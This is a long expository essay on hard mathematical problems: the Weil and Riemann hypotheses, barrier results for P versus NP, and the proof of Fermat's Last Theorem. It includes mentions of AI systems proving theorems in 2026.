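This formula comes from the study of continuous shapes, but a finite field contains only separate points. Grothendieck, working with Michael Artin (Emil's son) and others, developed étale cohomology, a theory of holes that works anyway. He replaced Weil's foundations with much more general objects called schemes. By the mid-1960s this work had settled everything except the hypothesis itself, although Bernard Dwork had already proved by other means that the zeta function is a ratio of polynomials.

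Grothendieck hoped to derive the hypothesis from his "standard conjectures", which would have extended Weil's positivity argument to higher dimensions, but nobody could prove them. His former student Pierre Deligne found a proof that didn't need them and published it in 1974. 凤凰网's *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026) lists Deligne's main tools, including a method that Robert Rankin had devised for quite different problems in number theory.

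Deligne bounded the numbers indirectly. A simple version of the idea is to prove, for every n, a slightly weak bound on the nth power of α, such as |α|ⁿ ≤ q^(n/2 + 3/2). Taking nth roots gives |α| ≤ q^(1/2 + 3/(2n)), and the extra 3/(2n) in the exponent goes to zero as n grows. Zhang (2026) notes in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* that all three earlier proofs of Deligne's later, more general theorem rely on this trick.

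Zhang's subject is a fourth proof, which GPT-6 Astra found in November 2026 by developing an idea from a footnote by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Its core takes up less than six pages. The main estimate bounds a sum over n variables whose terms oscillate with the value of x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙ₋₁xₙ. The sum has qⁿ terms of size at most 1, but the total is at most q^((n+1)/2). The proof of this bound applies a standard Fourier transform identity repeatedly, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which undergraduates learn, once. The products must overlap, because with separate pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and so on, there is too little cancellation for the trick with nth roots to work.

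Zhang stresses that only this part is elementary, because the proof still needs Grothendieck's theory of étale cohomology. Several of Deligne's tools, however, have turned out to be unnecessary.

### Why the proof did not transfer

Weil's work met Hilbert's standard for solving an easier problem, because its concepts could be generalized. They extended to equations in more variables over finite fields, but not to the integers.

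The main obstacle was finding a counterpart to the surface C × C for the integers. Algebraically, forming this surface means combining polynomials in x with polynomials in y to get polynomials in both. This works because the two systems share only their constants, the elements of the finite field. The integers have no smaller system of constants. Every positive integer is a sum of 1s, and the number 1 is the same in both copies. Combining the integers with themselves therefore only gives the integers again, with no surface on which to draw a diagonal.

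The integers also lack a Frobenius map. Over the field of five elements, (u + v)⁵ = u⁵ + v⁵, because the other terms in the expansion have coefficients 5 and 10, which equal 0 in this field. Taking fifth powers therefore turns any solution of an equation into a solution of the same equation. No power above the first does this for integers.

Some mathematicians tried to supply the missing geometry by imagining a "field with one element" beneath the integers. No such field exists in the ordinary sense, and *A taste of Weil theory in characteristic one* (2015) states that "not much is known" about what should take its place. Connes and Caterina Consani proposed a different framework, in which the sum of two positive numbers is the larger of the two, so 1 + 1 = 1. Raising numbers to any positive power then preserves addition, which gives a family of Frobenius maps. But Connes wrote in 2015 that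 it was still unclear whether this was the right setting for the last step of the proof.

Artin's separate conjecture about relatives of the zeta function gave another reason to distrust the analogy as a guide. In an email that Milne quotes, Jean-Pierre Serre observed that over finite fields there are elementary proofs of the Riemann hypothesis for curves, but no elementary proof of Artin's conjecture. For number fields, by contrast, mathematicians as of 2015 had proved several non-trivial cases of Artin's conjecture but none of the Riemann hypothesis.

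### What the easier version gave

Weil's theorem was evidence for the original hypothesis, because it covers infinitely many zeta functions defined in much the same way as Riemann's. It is hard to say how strong this evidence was. The zeta function of a curve depends on only 2g numbers such as α and β, whereas Riemann's has infinitely many zeros with no such finite description. Weil's proof also used features that the integers lack.

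The bounds on exponential sums were a more definite gain. The Kloosterman sum, for example, adds the terms e^(2πi(x + 1/x)/p) for x from 1 to p − 1, with 1/x computed modulo p. Each term has absolute value 1, so for p = 101 the total could in principle reach 100. Weil's theorem shows that it is at most 2√101, or about 20. Deligne's results give similar bounds in several variables, which Yitang Zhang used in 2013 to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million.

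The new geometry went much further than the problem required. Schemes became the standard language of algebraic geometry. Weil also developed a general theory of abelian varieties, which later helped settle Hilbert's tenth problem for rings of integers. In a 1942 letter to Emil Artin, he suggested that adding more and more roots of unity to a number field is the nearest counterpart of enlarging a finite field. Milne reads the letter as a forecast of Iwasawa theory, now a major branch of number theory.

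The analogue also helped with a puzzle about the original zeros. In the early 1970s Hugh Montgomery and Freeman Dyson noticed that the gaps between these zeros seem to follow the same statistics as the eigenvalues of large random matrices, but nobody knew of a matrix that would explain this. Over a finite field such a matrix exists, because α and β are the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how F acts on the loops. In 1999 Nicholas Katz and Peter Sarnak used Deligne's work to prove that the gaps over finite fields follow random-matrix statistics, on average over curves of growing genus and over ever larger fields. They also predicted which type of random matrix should describe each family of zeta functions over the integers.

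Specialists kept the two hypotheses distinct, so none of this was problem substitution. *The Riemann Hypothesis for L-Functions of Linearly Constrained Kloosterman Families* (2026), for instance, states that it does not concern the classical zeta function.

Still, the analogue arguably misled people. Weil's proof made finding a surface for the integers look like the way forward, and able mathematicians spent decades looking for one without completing a proof. Connes would probably not call this a failure, because he values creating new concepts above "problem solving" and hoped the hypothesis would remain a motivation for a long time. That priority is reasonable, but it makes it very hard to tell when an approach has stopped leading to the original goal.

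In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a second proof of the analogue for curves of the form y² = f(x), an elementary one that does not need the surface C × C. He constructed a function of fairly low degree that vanishes many times at each point he wanted to count. If a function of degree D vanishes m times at each of N points, then mN is at most D, so N is at most D/m. The proof of the original hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 descends from Stepanov's argument. Rubinstein (2026) checked that proof by machine in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The easier version therefore did contain a usable idea, but it came from Stepanov's proof rather than the one that had inspired most of the new geometry.

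## Results that rule out whole methods of proof, 1975 to now

Since 1975, computer scientists working on P versus NP have proved several barrier results, each showing that a whole class of methods cannot solve the problem. Mathematicians who looked for a surface attached to the integers had no comparable way to find out whether their search was hopeless. A barrier result leaves open every method outside the class, whereas Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove at all.

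### P versus NP

Suppose there are 100 people in a room, and we want to know whether some 20 of them all know each other. We can check a proposed group by asking about its 190 pairs. Finding such a group is much harder, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 17,000 years to test them all. Faster searches exist, but nobody has found one whose running time always stays below a fixed power of the number of people, such as its cube.

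P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves within a limit of this kind, where n is the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check within such a limit. The acquaintance problem is in NP and is NP-complete, meaning a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So P equals NP exactly if the acquaintance problem has a fast algorithm. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP and that the question was still open on 28 November 2026.

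Checking a formal proof is fast, so if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000 that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes.

### Relativization

The oldest way to prove that a problem is hard is diagonalization, the method behind the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem. In the 1960s Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns applied it to running time. An algorithm can tell whether a program stops within 2ⁿ steps by running it for that long, but they showed that no algorithm can always tell in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. It was natural to hope that a refinement of the argument would separate P from NP.

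In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that diagonalization alone cannot settle whether P equals NP. Diagonal arguments involve running programs without examining how they work, so they remain valid if every program gains access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that determines in a single step whether any given string belongs to some fixed set. Complexity theorists say that such arguments relativize. The three constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which the two differ, so no argument that relativizes can settle the question.

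Their first oracle, A, can answer any question of the form "does program p accept input x using at most m squares of memory?" The number m has to be written as a row of m strokes, so any question about a large memory is long. A program with no oracle and a moderate amount of memory can solve any NP problem whose proofs are checked with the help of A. It tries every possible proof, erasing each before starting the next. When the check requires a question to A, the program works out the answer by running p. This may take exponentially long, but it needs little memory, so a fast program with access to A can get the result by asking A one question, which means that P = NP with this oracle.

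The second oracle, B, is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, and the problem is whether B contains any string of length n. This is in NP because such a string is itself a proof, which one query to the oracle can confirm. We build B so that every fast program gets the problem wrong for some length. If the first program takes at most n³ steps, then for n = 20 it can query at most 8,000 of the 1,048,576 strings of that length. We run it and answer "no" to every query. If it outputs that B contains a string of length 20, we leave them all out. If it outputs that B contains none, we put in one it did not query. The program is wrong either way. For each later program, we choose a length greater than that of any string that has come up so far, so that the earlier answers stay correct. No fast program therefore solves the problem, so P ≠ NP with oracle B.

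A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also work with oracle A, where the statement is false, and a relativizing proof of P = NP would also work with oracle B. Any solution must therefore use some fact about ordinary computation that can fail when an oracle is added. *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (Kolokolova, 2016) surveys a way of treating such barriers as independence results. Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani had earlier given axioms that capture relativizing arguments, and P ≠ NP can be neither proved nor refuted from them. This resembles Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, but these axioms are deliberately much weaker than those of ordinary mathematics.

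### Natural proofs

Partly because of this barrier, complexity theorists turned in the 1980s from logic to circuits. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes n bits as input. Any fast algorithm yields a small circuit for each input length, meaning one with fewer gates than some fixed power of n. Proving that some NP problem has no small circuits would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

The first results were encouraging. Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, showed that small circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. They fixed most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with one input fixed at 0 always outputs 0, so large gates tend to become constant. After a few rounds, the circuit's output depends on hardly any inputs, but the correct answer still depends on every input left free.

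In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that any circuit without NOT gates that solves the acquaintance problem must be large. For some months this looked like a possible route to proving P ≠ NP, since NOT gates might make little difference to a circuit's size. But Razborov then proved a similar bound for pairing everybody in the room with an acquaintance, a problem that has a fast algorithm. His bounds thus showed how weak circuits without NOT gates are, and revealed little about how hard the acquaintance problem is.

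In the 1990s Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why this kind of work had stalled. One can describe a function of n bits by a table that lists its output for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A proof that some function has no small circuits typically picks out a property of such tables. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if its property is

- constructive: an algorithm can check it in time bounded by a fixed power of the table's length, 2ⁿ;
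- large: a substantial share of all functions have it;
- useful: no function with small circuits has it.

The proof about odd numbers of 1s is natural in this sense. It relies on the fact that the function stays unpredictable after most of its inputs are fixed, and nearly all random functions share this property.

The difficulty comes from pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers generate from a short secret key. For n = 20, a table has 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. A key of 1,000 bits can produce at most 2^1,000 of them, all of which have small circuits. But if the cryptography is sound, nobody without the key can distinguish such a table from one filled in by coin tosses in a reasonable time.

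A natural proof against small circuits would provide a way to tell pseudorandom tables from truly random ones, by checking whether a table has the property used in the proof. A truly random table has a good chance of passing because the property is large, while a pseudorandom table never passes because the property is useful. The check is reasonably quick because the property is constructive. Its running time still grows exponentially with n, but this does not make the pseudorandom tables secure, because the key can be so long that cryptographers would expect any attack to take far longer.

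A natural proof that certain functions are hard would also provide an algorithm for breaking codes. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later constructed pseudorandom functions that are secure if factoring large numbers is hard enough, so such a proof would yield a surprisingly fast way to factor. Unlike relativization, this barrier depends on an unproved assumption. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most people who believe P ≠ NP also accept it.

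The result undermined the plan of extending the methods of the 1980s step by step to more powerful circuits. It did not cover diagonalization, which exploits a special feature of one function and does not apply to random functions. But relativization already limited what diagonalization could prove, so the obvious next move was to combine diagonalization with the circuit methods.

### Algebrization

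Interactive proofs provided a way to combine them. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time poses random challenges to a powerful but untrustworthy prover. IP is the class of problems for which the prover can convince the checker in this way that the answer is "yes", and PSPACE is the class of problems that algorithms can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Around 1990 several researchers, including Fortnow, developed the ideas that Adi Shamir used to prove that IP = PSPACE.

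Their main tool, arithmetization, turns logical formulas into polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomial matches the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it also has values at other numbers, such as 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover lies about a polynomial, evaluating it at a random point will probably reveal the lie.

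This proof does not relativize, because an oracle has no formula to turn into a polynomial. Adam Bouland and four colleagues recently illustrated this by constructing an oracle with which some problems that a quantum computer solves quickly are outside IP, although without an oracle all such problems are in IP (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026).

Researchers combined arithmetization with diagonalization to prove circuit bounds in ways that avoided both barriers. *Algebrization* (2008), by Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson, identified another barrier. It gave the simulating program access to both the oracle and a polynomial that extends it. For example, if an oracle's strings of length 2 are 01 and 10, the polynomial x + y − 2xy equals 1 for these strings and 0 for 00 and 11. The program may also ask for the polynomial's value at other points, such as x = 3 and y = 2, where it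 is −7. IP = PSPACE and similar theorems still hold with this extra access, so Aaronson and Wigderson say that they algebrize. But P = NP with some oracles of this kind and P ≠ NP with others, so arithmetization cannot settle whether P = NP without some further idea.

Ryan Williams supplied such an idea for a much easier problem in a paper published in 2011. He proved that some problem in NEXP has no small ACC circuits. NEXP is a class like NP but with proofs that may be exponentially long, and ACC circuits have a fixed number of layers and may contain gates that count modulo a fixed number such as 6. Williams found an algorithm that decides whether an ACC circuit ever outputs 1, somewhat faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. If every problem in NEXP had small ACC circuits, one could guess a circuit that describes a long computation and use this algorithm to check it. That would solve some problems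 in NEXP faster than diagonalization allows.

In *Anti-Complexitism*, Aaronson defends the result against critics who thought it trivial. He grants that it is "pathetically weak" compared with what researchers believe to be true, but points out that the proof gets around all three barriers. The proof needed a fast algorithm for one problem to show that another is hard.

### Geometric complexity theory

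One program designed with the natural proofs barrier in mind starts from a question Leslie Valiant raised in the 1970s about two polynomials, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, too, the permanent has the same terms as the determinant but with every sign positive. Determinants are easy to compute, but no fast method for permanents is known. The 2 × 2 permanent equals the determinant of the matrix with rows a, −b and c, d. Writing the 3 × 3 permanent as a determinant takes a 7 × 7 matrix. Valiant conjectured that the size of the matrix needed for the n × n permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

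In 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni introduced geometric complexity theory as a way to prove this. Both polynomials have many symmetries. For instance, swapping two rows of a matrix leaves its permanent unchanged. Random polynomials have no such symmetries, so an argument based on symmetry need not be "large". Mulmuley and Sohoni considered all the polynomials obtained from a large determinant by changing variables and taking limits. If the permanent were among these, every symmetry type associated with it would also have to occur for the determinant. They hoped to find a type that occurs only for the permanent. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson called the program the only approach that even tried to deal with a difficulty beyond the three barriers.

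In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that this plan fails in its simplest form. When the determinant is larger than a certain fixed power of n, every symmetry type that occurs for the permanent also occurs for the determinant. Researchers could still try to compare how often each type occurs, but this is much harder.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, settling Valiant's question without the program. This implies that no small circuits built from addition and multiplication compute the permanent. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and handles one by comparing matrix ranks and the other by diagonalization. Ignoring a constant in the exponent, the resulting bound is n to the power (log n)^(1/3), which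 eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. But the exponent grows slowly and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 10 only when n is 2^1000.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks that both proofs evade the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalization. Mulmuley and Sohoni had identified an important question, but their approach to it turned out to be unnecessary. Fortnow writes that he cannot say what this means for the program.

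He also explains why the result does not bring P versus NP within reach. One can quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero by evaluating it at random numbers. For circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, the corresponding question is NP-complete even with only two layers of AND and OR gates. Algebraic circuits may therefore be much weaker, and a method that proves limits on what they can compute may not work on circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Computational Complexity concludes that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

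A day later, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) said that its author felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". His main reason seems to be the pace of discovery. OpenAI had just proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and that no algorithm can improve the exponent, and Aaronson had never expected a bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow's argument is more specific, but similar caution about other famous problems has held up poorly in 2026.

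### The parity problem in sieve theory

Number theorists have known of a similar barrier since the 1940s. A sieve looks for primes in a set of numbers by removing the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on. To estimate how many numbers survive, it uses only roughly how many numbers in the set are divisible by each whole number. Atle Selberg showed that this information is not enough to detect primes.

Of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, 493 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and 507 have an odd number. Of the 100 multiples of 10 in this range, 49 are in the even set and 51 are in the odd set. As the range grows, the multiples of any fixed number stay almost equally divided between the two sets, so a sieve has practically the same information about both. But all 168 primes up to 1,000 are in the odd set, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. Any minimum number of primes that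 a sieve guarantees for the odd set must also hold for the even set, which has none, so the sieve cannot guarantee any primes.

Selberg's example works like the oracles of Baker, Gill and Solovay. Both provide a situation that the method cannot distinguish from the real one, but in which the desired conclusion is false.

In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Goldbach's conjecture requires the second number to be prime, but the kind of sieve he used cannot exclude numbers with two prime factors. GPT-6 Astra's weaker version of the conjecture does exclude them, because both numbers in its sum have an odd number of prime factors, but it does not limit how many. The two theorems together do not prove the conjecture, because they may apply to different pairs of numbers.

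John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got past the parity problem in 1998, when they proved that infinitely many primes, such as 17 = 1² + 2⁴, have the form a² + b⁴. They gave the sieve additional information about signs, which are plus for numbers with an even number of prime factors and minus for the others. Roughly speaking, they showed that these signs nearly cancel in certain sums over products mn of the form a² + b⁴. They would not cancel if all these products had an even number of prime factors, so the result excludes situations like Selberg's. The proof used the factorization a² + b⁴ = (a + b²i)(a − b²i). Most sets of numbers have no such factorization, so the success did not carry over automatically to Goldbach's conjecture.

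### Do barriers discourage work?

A common complaint is that barriers give researchers a respectable excuse for not solving their problems. Aaronson, in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, jokes that one could define complexity theory as "the field concerned with deep, nontrivial, mathematically-sophisticated justifications for failure". A young researcher who learns that three classes of methods cannot prove P ≠ NP may reasonably choose another topic.

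Defenders of barrier results usually reply that a barrier describes what a successful proof must do. Razborov and Rudich stressed that they were not advising anyone to give up, and Friedlander and Iwaniec knew exactly what kind of information their sieve lacked. Barriers also save time. An argument for P ≠ NP that would work equally well with every oracle must contain a mistake, so readers can reject it without finding the faulty line.

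This reply seems right for proved barriers, but the complaint has more force when a barrier is only suspected. People had long spoken of a natural proofs barrier for algebraic circuits, although its assumptions were much less well supported than those of the original. In October 2026, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* showed that a fairly weak system of axioms can carry out known proofs about such circuits, including some of the strongest. If a certain conjecture holds, that system cannot prove the bounds needed for VP ≠ VNP. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP followed within weeks. They do not refute the conjecture, but if it is true, they must use reasoning that the weak system cannot reproduce. Perhaps the problem's reputation had kept people from trying a direct approach. They may also have tried and failed without our knowing, since unsuccessful attempts are rarely published.

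In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch observes that proved barriers each rule out a particular technique, but people want to know whether all known techniques together are insufficient. He considers whether ten years of failure by AI systems, which are good at combining known ideas, would show that they are. He thinks it probably would not, because the systems may still miss some connections between distant parts of mathematics, and because the companies may lose interest and stop trying.

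## Fermat's Last Theorem and the modularity conjecture, 1637 to 2001

No known technique could prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries, because the theory it needed did not exist yet. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book, adding that he had a marvellous proof that the margin was too narrow to hold. Corry (2007), in *On the History of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, thinks Fermat soon noticed a mistake in the proof, because he later mentioned only the cases n = 3 and n = 4 in his letters.

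Fermat left a proof for n = 4. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for one exponent also gives a solution for any factor of it. For example, a solution for n = 15 would give one for n = 5, because a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵. That left only the odd primes to prove.

### An isolated puzzle

In 1816 a friend urged Gauss to compete for a prize that the Paris Academy had offered for a proof. Gauss replied, in a letter reproduced in Today in Science History's *Fermat Theorem Quotes*, that the theorem had "very little interest" for him as an isolated proposition, because he could easily write down many others that nobody could prove or disprove. Euler had in fact already proposed a similar one, that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. It stood until 1988, when Noam Elkies found that

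2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴.

Corry argues that most leading mathematicians gave Fermat's theorem little serious attention, though he admits that some may have tried, failed and published nothing. Sophie Germain was the first to develop a general strategy. For n = 5, it uses the prime 11, which is 2 × 5 + 1. A fifth power leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 when divided by 11. If 11 divides none of a, b and c, then a⁵ + b⁵ leaves 0, 2 or 9, but c⁵ leaves 1 or 10, so the two cannot be equal. Any solution must therefore have 11 dividing one of the three numbers. Germain used conditions of this kind to prove, for every odd prime exponent below 197, that the exponent itself must divide one of them, which restricts the possible solutions but does not rule them out.

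Hilbert praised Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900 but left it off his list. Kleiner (2000) recounts in *From Fermat to Wiles* that when someone asked Hilbert why he had never tried to prove it, he answered that he would first need three years of intensive study and could not spare them for a probable failure.

The German mathematician Paul Wolfskehl left 100,000 marks for a proof, and the Göttingen Academy opened the competition in 1908. Popular accounts say the theorem had saved him from suicide, a story Corry rejects in *Calculating the Limits of Poetic License*. According to its announcement, *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), the academy would accept only published work and would wait at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, so that other mathematicians could look for mistakes. Even so, people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing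 Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The ideas that led to the eventual proof came from people working on other questions.

### Kummer's ideal numbers

The problem had its first major payoff in the 1840s. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved the theorem for every exponent. For an odd prime p, he factored the left side of the equation:

a^p + b^p = (a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) … (a + ζ^(p−1)b), where ζ = e^(2πi/p).

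The product is c^p, so Lamé reasoned that if the factors have no common divisor, each must be a pth power. This rule holds for whole numbers. For example, 4 × 9 = 6², and 4 and 9 are both squares. But Joseph Liouville, who was in the audience, pointed out that Lamé had not proved the rule for his new numbers. The rule depends on unique factorization, which for whole numbers means that each one splits into primes in only one way.

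Unique factorization fails among the numbers x + y√−5, with x and y whole numbers:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors splits further. If the size of x + y√−5 is defined as x² + 5y², the size of a product is the product of the sizes. The four factors have sizes 4, 9, 6 and 6, so any smaller factor would have size 2 or 3, which x² + 5y² can never equal. Lamé's rule also fails for these numbers. The numbers 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 have no common divisor except 1 and −1, and their product is 3², but neither is a square or minus a square.

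Kummer had already found that unique factorization fails for some of Lamé's numbers, the first case being p = 23. He restored it by adding what he called ideal numbers. In the example with √−5, we can add

r = √2, s = (1 + √−5)/√2 and t = (1 − √−5)/√2.

Then 2 = r², 3 = st, 1 + √−5 = rs and 1 − √−5 = rt, so both factorizations of 6 become r × r × s × t. Also, 2 + √−5 = −t² and 2 − √−5 = −s², so each is now, up to sign, the square of an ideal number that is not an ordinary one.

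The same difficulty arises with pth powers in Lamé's argument. Kummer could complete the proof when p is a regular prime, meaning that an ideal number must be ordinary if its pth power is. All odd primes below 100 are regular except 37, 59 and 67, and Kummer dealt with those three separately. But there are infinitely many irregular primes, so his method could not prove the whole theorem.

Historians have questioned Hilbert's claim that Fermat's problem led Kummer to ideal numbers. Harold Edwards, who studied Kummer's papers in the 1970s, concluded that Kummer mainly wanted general reciprocity laws, which Gauss had valued far more than Fermat's theorem. Kummer's letter to Liouville, which Kleiner quotes, fits this view. Kummer had published his findings on factorization three years before Lamé's announcement, and he described Fermat's theorem as an application of the theory. Fermat's problem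 demonstrated the usefulness of ideal numbers, but Kummer might well have invented them without it.

### Elliptic curves and modular forms

By 1993 mathematicians had combined Kummer's ideas with computers to prove the theorem for all exponents below four million. In 1983 Gerd Faltings had proved that, for each exponent above 2, Fermat's equation has only finitely many solutions without common factors. His result followed from a much more general theorem about curves, and the full proof would also come from a general theorem.

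This one concerns elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, the curve's error term is again p + 1 minus its number of points modulo p. The error terms for the first few odd primes are:

| Prime | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error term | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Now multiply q by (1 − q⁴ⁿ)²(1 − q⁸ⁿ)² for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The result is

q − 2q⁵ − 3q⁹ + 6q¹³ + 2q¹⁷ − q²⁵ − …

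For every odd prime p, the coefficient of q^p is the curve's error term at p.

This series is a modular form. To see its symmetries, write q = e^(2πiz), where z is a complex number with positive imaginary part. A modular form of weight 2 and level N is a function f of z that has a derivative everywhere and satisfies

f((Az + B)/(Cz + D)) = (Cz + D)² f(z)

for all whole numbers A, B, C and D such that AD − BC = 1 and N divides C. The definition also limits how fast f can grow near the edge of the region where it is defined. If f tends to zero there in a suitable sense, it is a cusp form. The series above is a cusp form of weight 2 and level 32.

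The modularity conjecture says that for every elliptic curve with rational coefficients, there is a cusp form of weight 2 whose coefficient at each prime not dividing the level equals the curve's error term at that prime. Yutaka Taniyama proposed a version in 1955, which Goro Shimura and Weil later refined. The claim was surprising because nothing in the definition of an elliptic curve suggests that one highly symmetric function should determine its point counts modulo almost every prime. Barry Mazur recalled that mathematicians ignored it at first because it was so far ahead of its time.

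### From a solution to a contradiction

In 1985 Gerhard Frey connected this conjecture to Fermat's theorem. Suppose that a^p + b^p = c^p for some prime p of at least 5, and that a, b and c have no common factor. Frey used the supposed solution to build the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p).

The roots of the cubic are 0, a^p and −b^p, so the gaps between them are a^p, b^p and a^p + b^p, which equals c^p. It would be extraordinary for all three gaps to be pth powers. With the equation in its simplest form, the curve's discriminant, a number that measures how close the roots are to coinciding, is (abc)^(2p)/2⁸. Frey suspected that such a curve could not be modular.

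If the curve were modular, the level of its cusp form would be the product of the primes that divide abc, provided a, b and c are suitably arranged. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out that if one considers the coefficients only modulo p, an odd prime should become unnecessary in the level when its exponent in the discriminant is a multiple of p. This is true of every odd prime that divides abc, because the discriminant contains (abc)^(2p), but not of 2, because the discriminant also has 2⁸ in its denominator.

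In 1986 Ken Ribet proved the missing step, which is that if the Frey curve is modular, there is another cusp form, of weight 2 and level 2, whose coefficients agree with the curve's error terms modulo p at almost all primes. His theorem requires that the points of order p on the curve do not split up in a certain way, and earlier work by Mazur implies that they don't.

But no nonzero cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 exists. The number of independent cusp forms of weight 2 and level N equals the number of holes in a surface determined by N. For N = 32 the surface is a doughnut, whose one hole gives the single form used above. For N = 2 it is a sphere, which has no holes. A counterexample to Fermat's theorem would therefore produce an elliptic curve that is not modular, so the modularity conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem.

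### What Wiles and Taylor proved

Andrew Wiles had dreamed of proving the theorem since childhood. He heard of Ribet's result in 1986 and spent the next seven years working on the modularity conjecture, mostly in secret. He only needed to prove that all semistable curves are modular. These are roughly the curves whose cubic has at most two roots that coincide modulo any prime. Frey's curve has this property because a, b and c have no common factor.

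Wiles began with the nine points on a curve that give zero when multiplied by 3. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, and any symmetry of the algebraic numbers rearranges the points according to a 2 × 2 matrix with entries modulo 3. These matrices determine the curve's error terms modulo 3. Only 48 such matrices have an inverse, and they form a group simple enough for an earlier theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell to apply. In most cases, the theorem shows that the error terms agree modulo 3 with the coefficients of a modular form.

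Agreement modulo 3 is much weaker than equality, since 1 and 4 agree modulo 3. Wiles's main innovation was modularity lifting, which shows that, under suitable conditions, some modular form agrees with the curve modulo 9, 27 and every higher power of 3, and hence exactly. He studied all the extensions of the matrices modulo 3 to higher powers of 3 that have the properties expected of an elliptic curve. An algebraic object R describes all these extensions, and another, T, those that come from modular forms. Wiles proved that R and T are the same. The curve provides one of the extensions, so it must come from a modular form.

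When the matrices modulo 3 do not meet the conditions, Wiles found a second elliptic curve that has the same matrices as the first modulo 5 but does meet the conditions modulo 3. The second curve is modular by the argument above, so the first agrees with a modular form modulo 5. He could then lift from 5 instead of 3.

Wiles announced his proof in Cambridge in June 1993, but Nicholas Katz, one of the people checking it, found a serious gap. Wiles was close to giving up when he found a way to repair it in September 1994, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Their joint paper, which established a property of certain Hecke algebras that the argument needed, appeared in 1995 with Wiles's longer paper. The two papers prove that every semistable elliptic curve over the rationals is modular, which implies Fermat's theorem. In 1997 Wiles collected the Wolfskehl Prize, by then worth about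 $50,000. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor announced a proof that all elliptic curves over the rationals are modular in 1999 and published it in 2001.

### The puzzle and the larger goal

For most of its history, Fermat's Last Theorem had no direct link to the central questions of number theory. Ribet then connected it to the modularity conjecture, which number theorists already wanted to prove. Wiles said this connection had made his childhood dream "a respectable thing to work on", and he proved the theorem within a decade. Fermat's theorem was his reason for taking on the conjecture, which many experts considered out of reach. Without that motivation, someone would probably still have proved the conjecture eventually, but perhaps much later.

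Kleiner concludes that Gauss misjudged the problem. This seems a little unfair, because Gauss also wrote in 1816 that he hoped to develop a larger theory in which Fermat's theorem would be "one of the least interesting corollaries". He never developed that theory and could not have foreseen modular forms of the kind Wiles used, but the theorem did turn out to be a corollary of something more important. If Gauss made a mistake, he underestimated how strongly an isolated puzzle can attract people to the theory that solves it.

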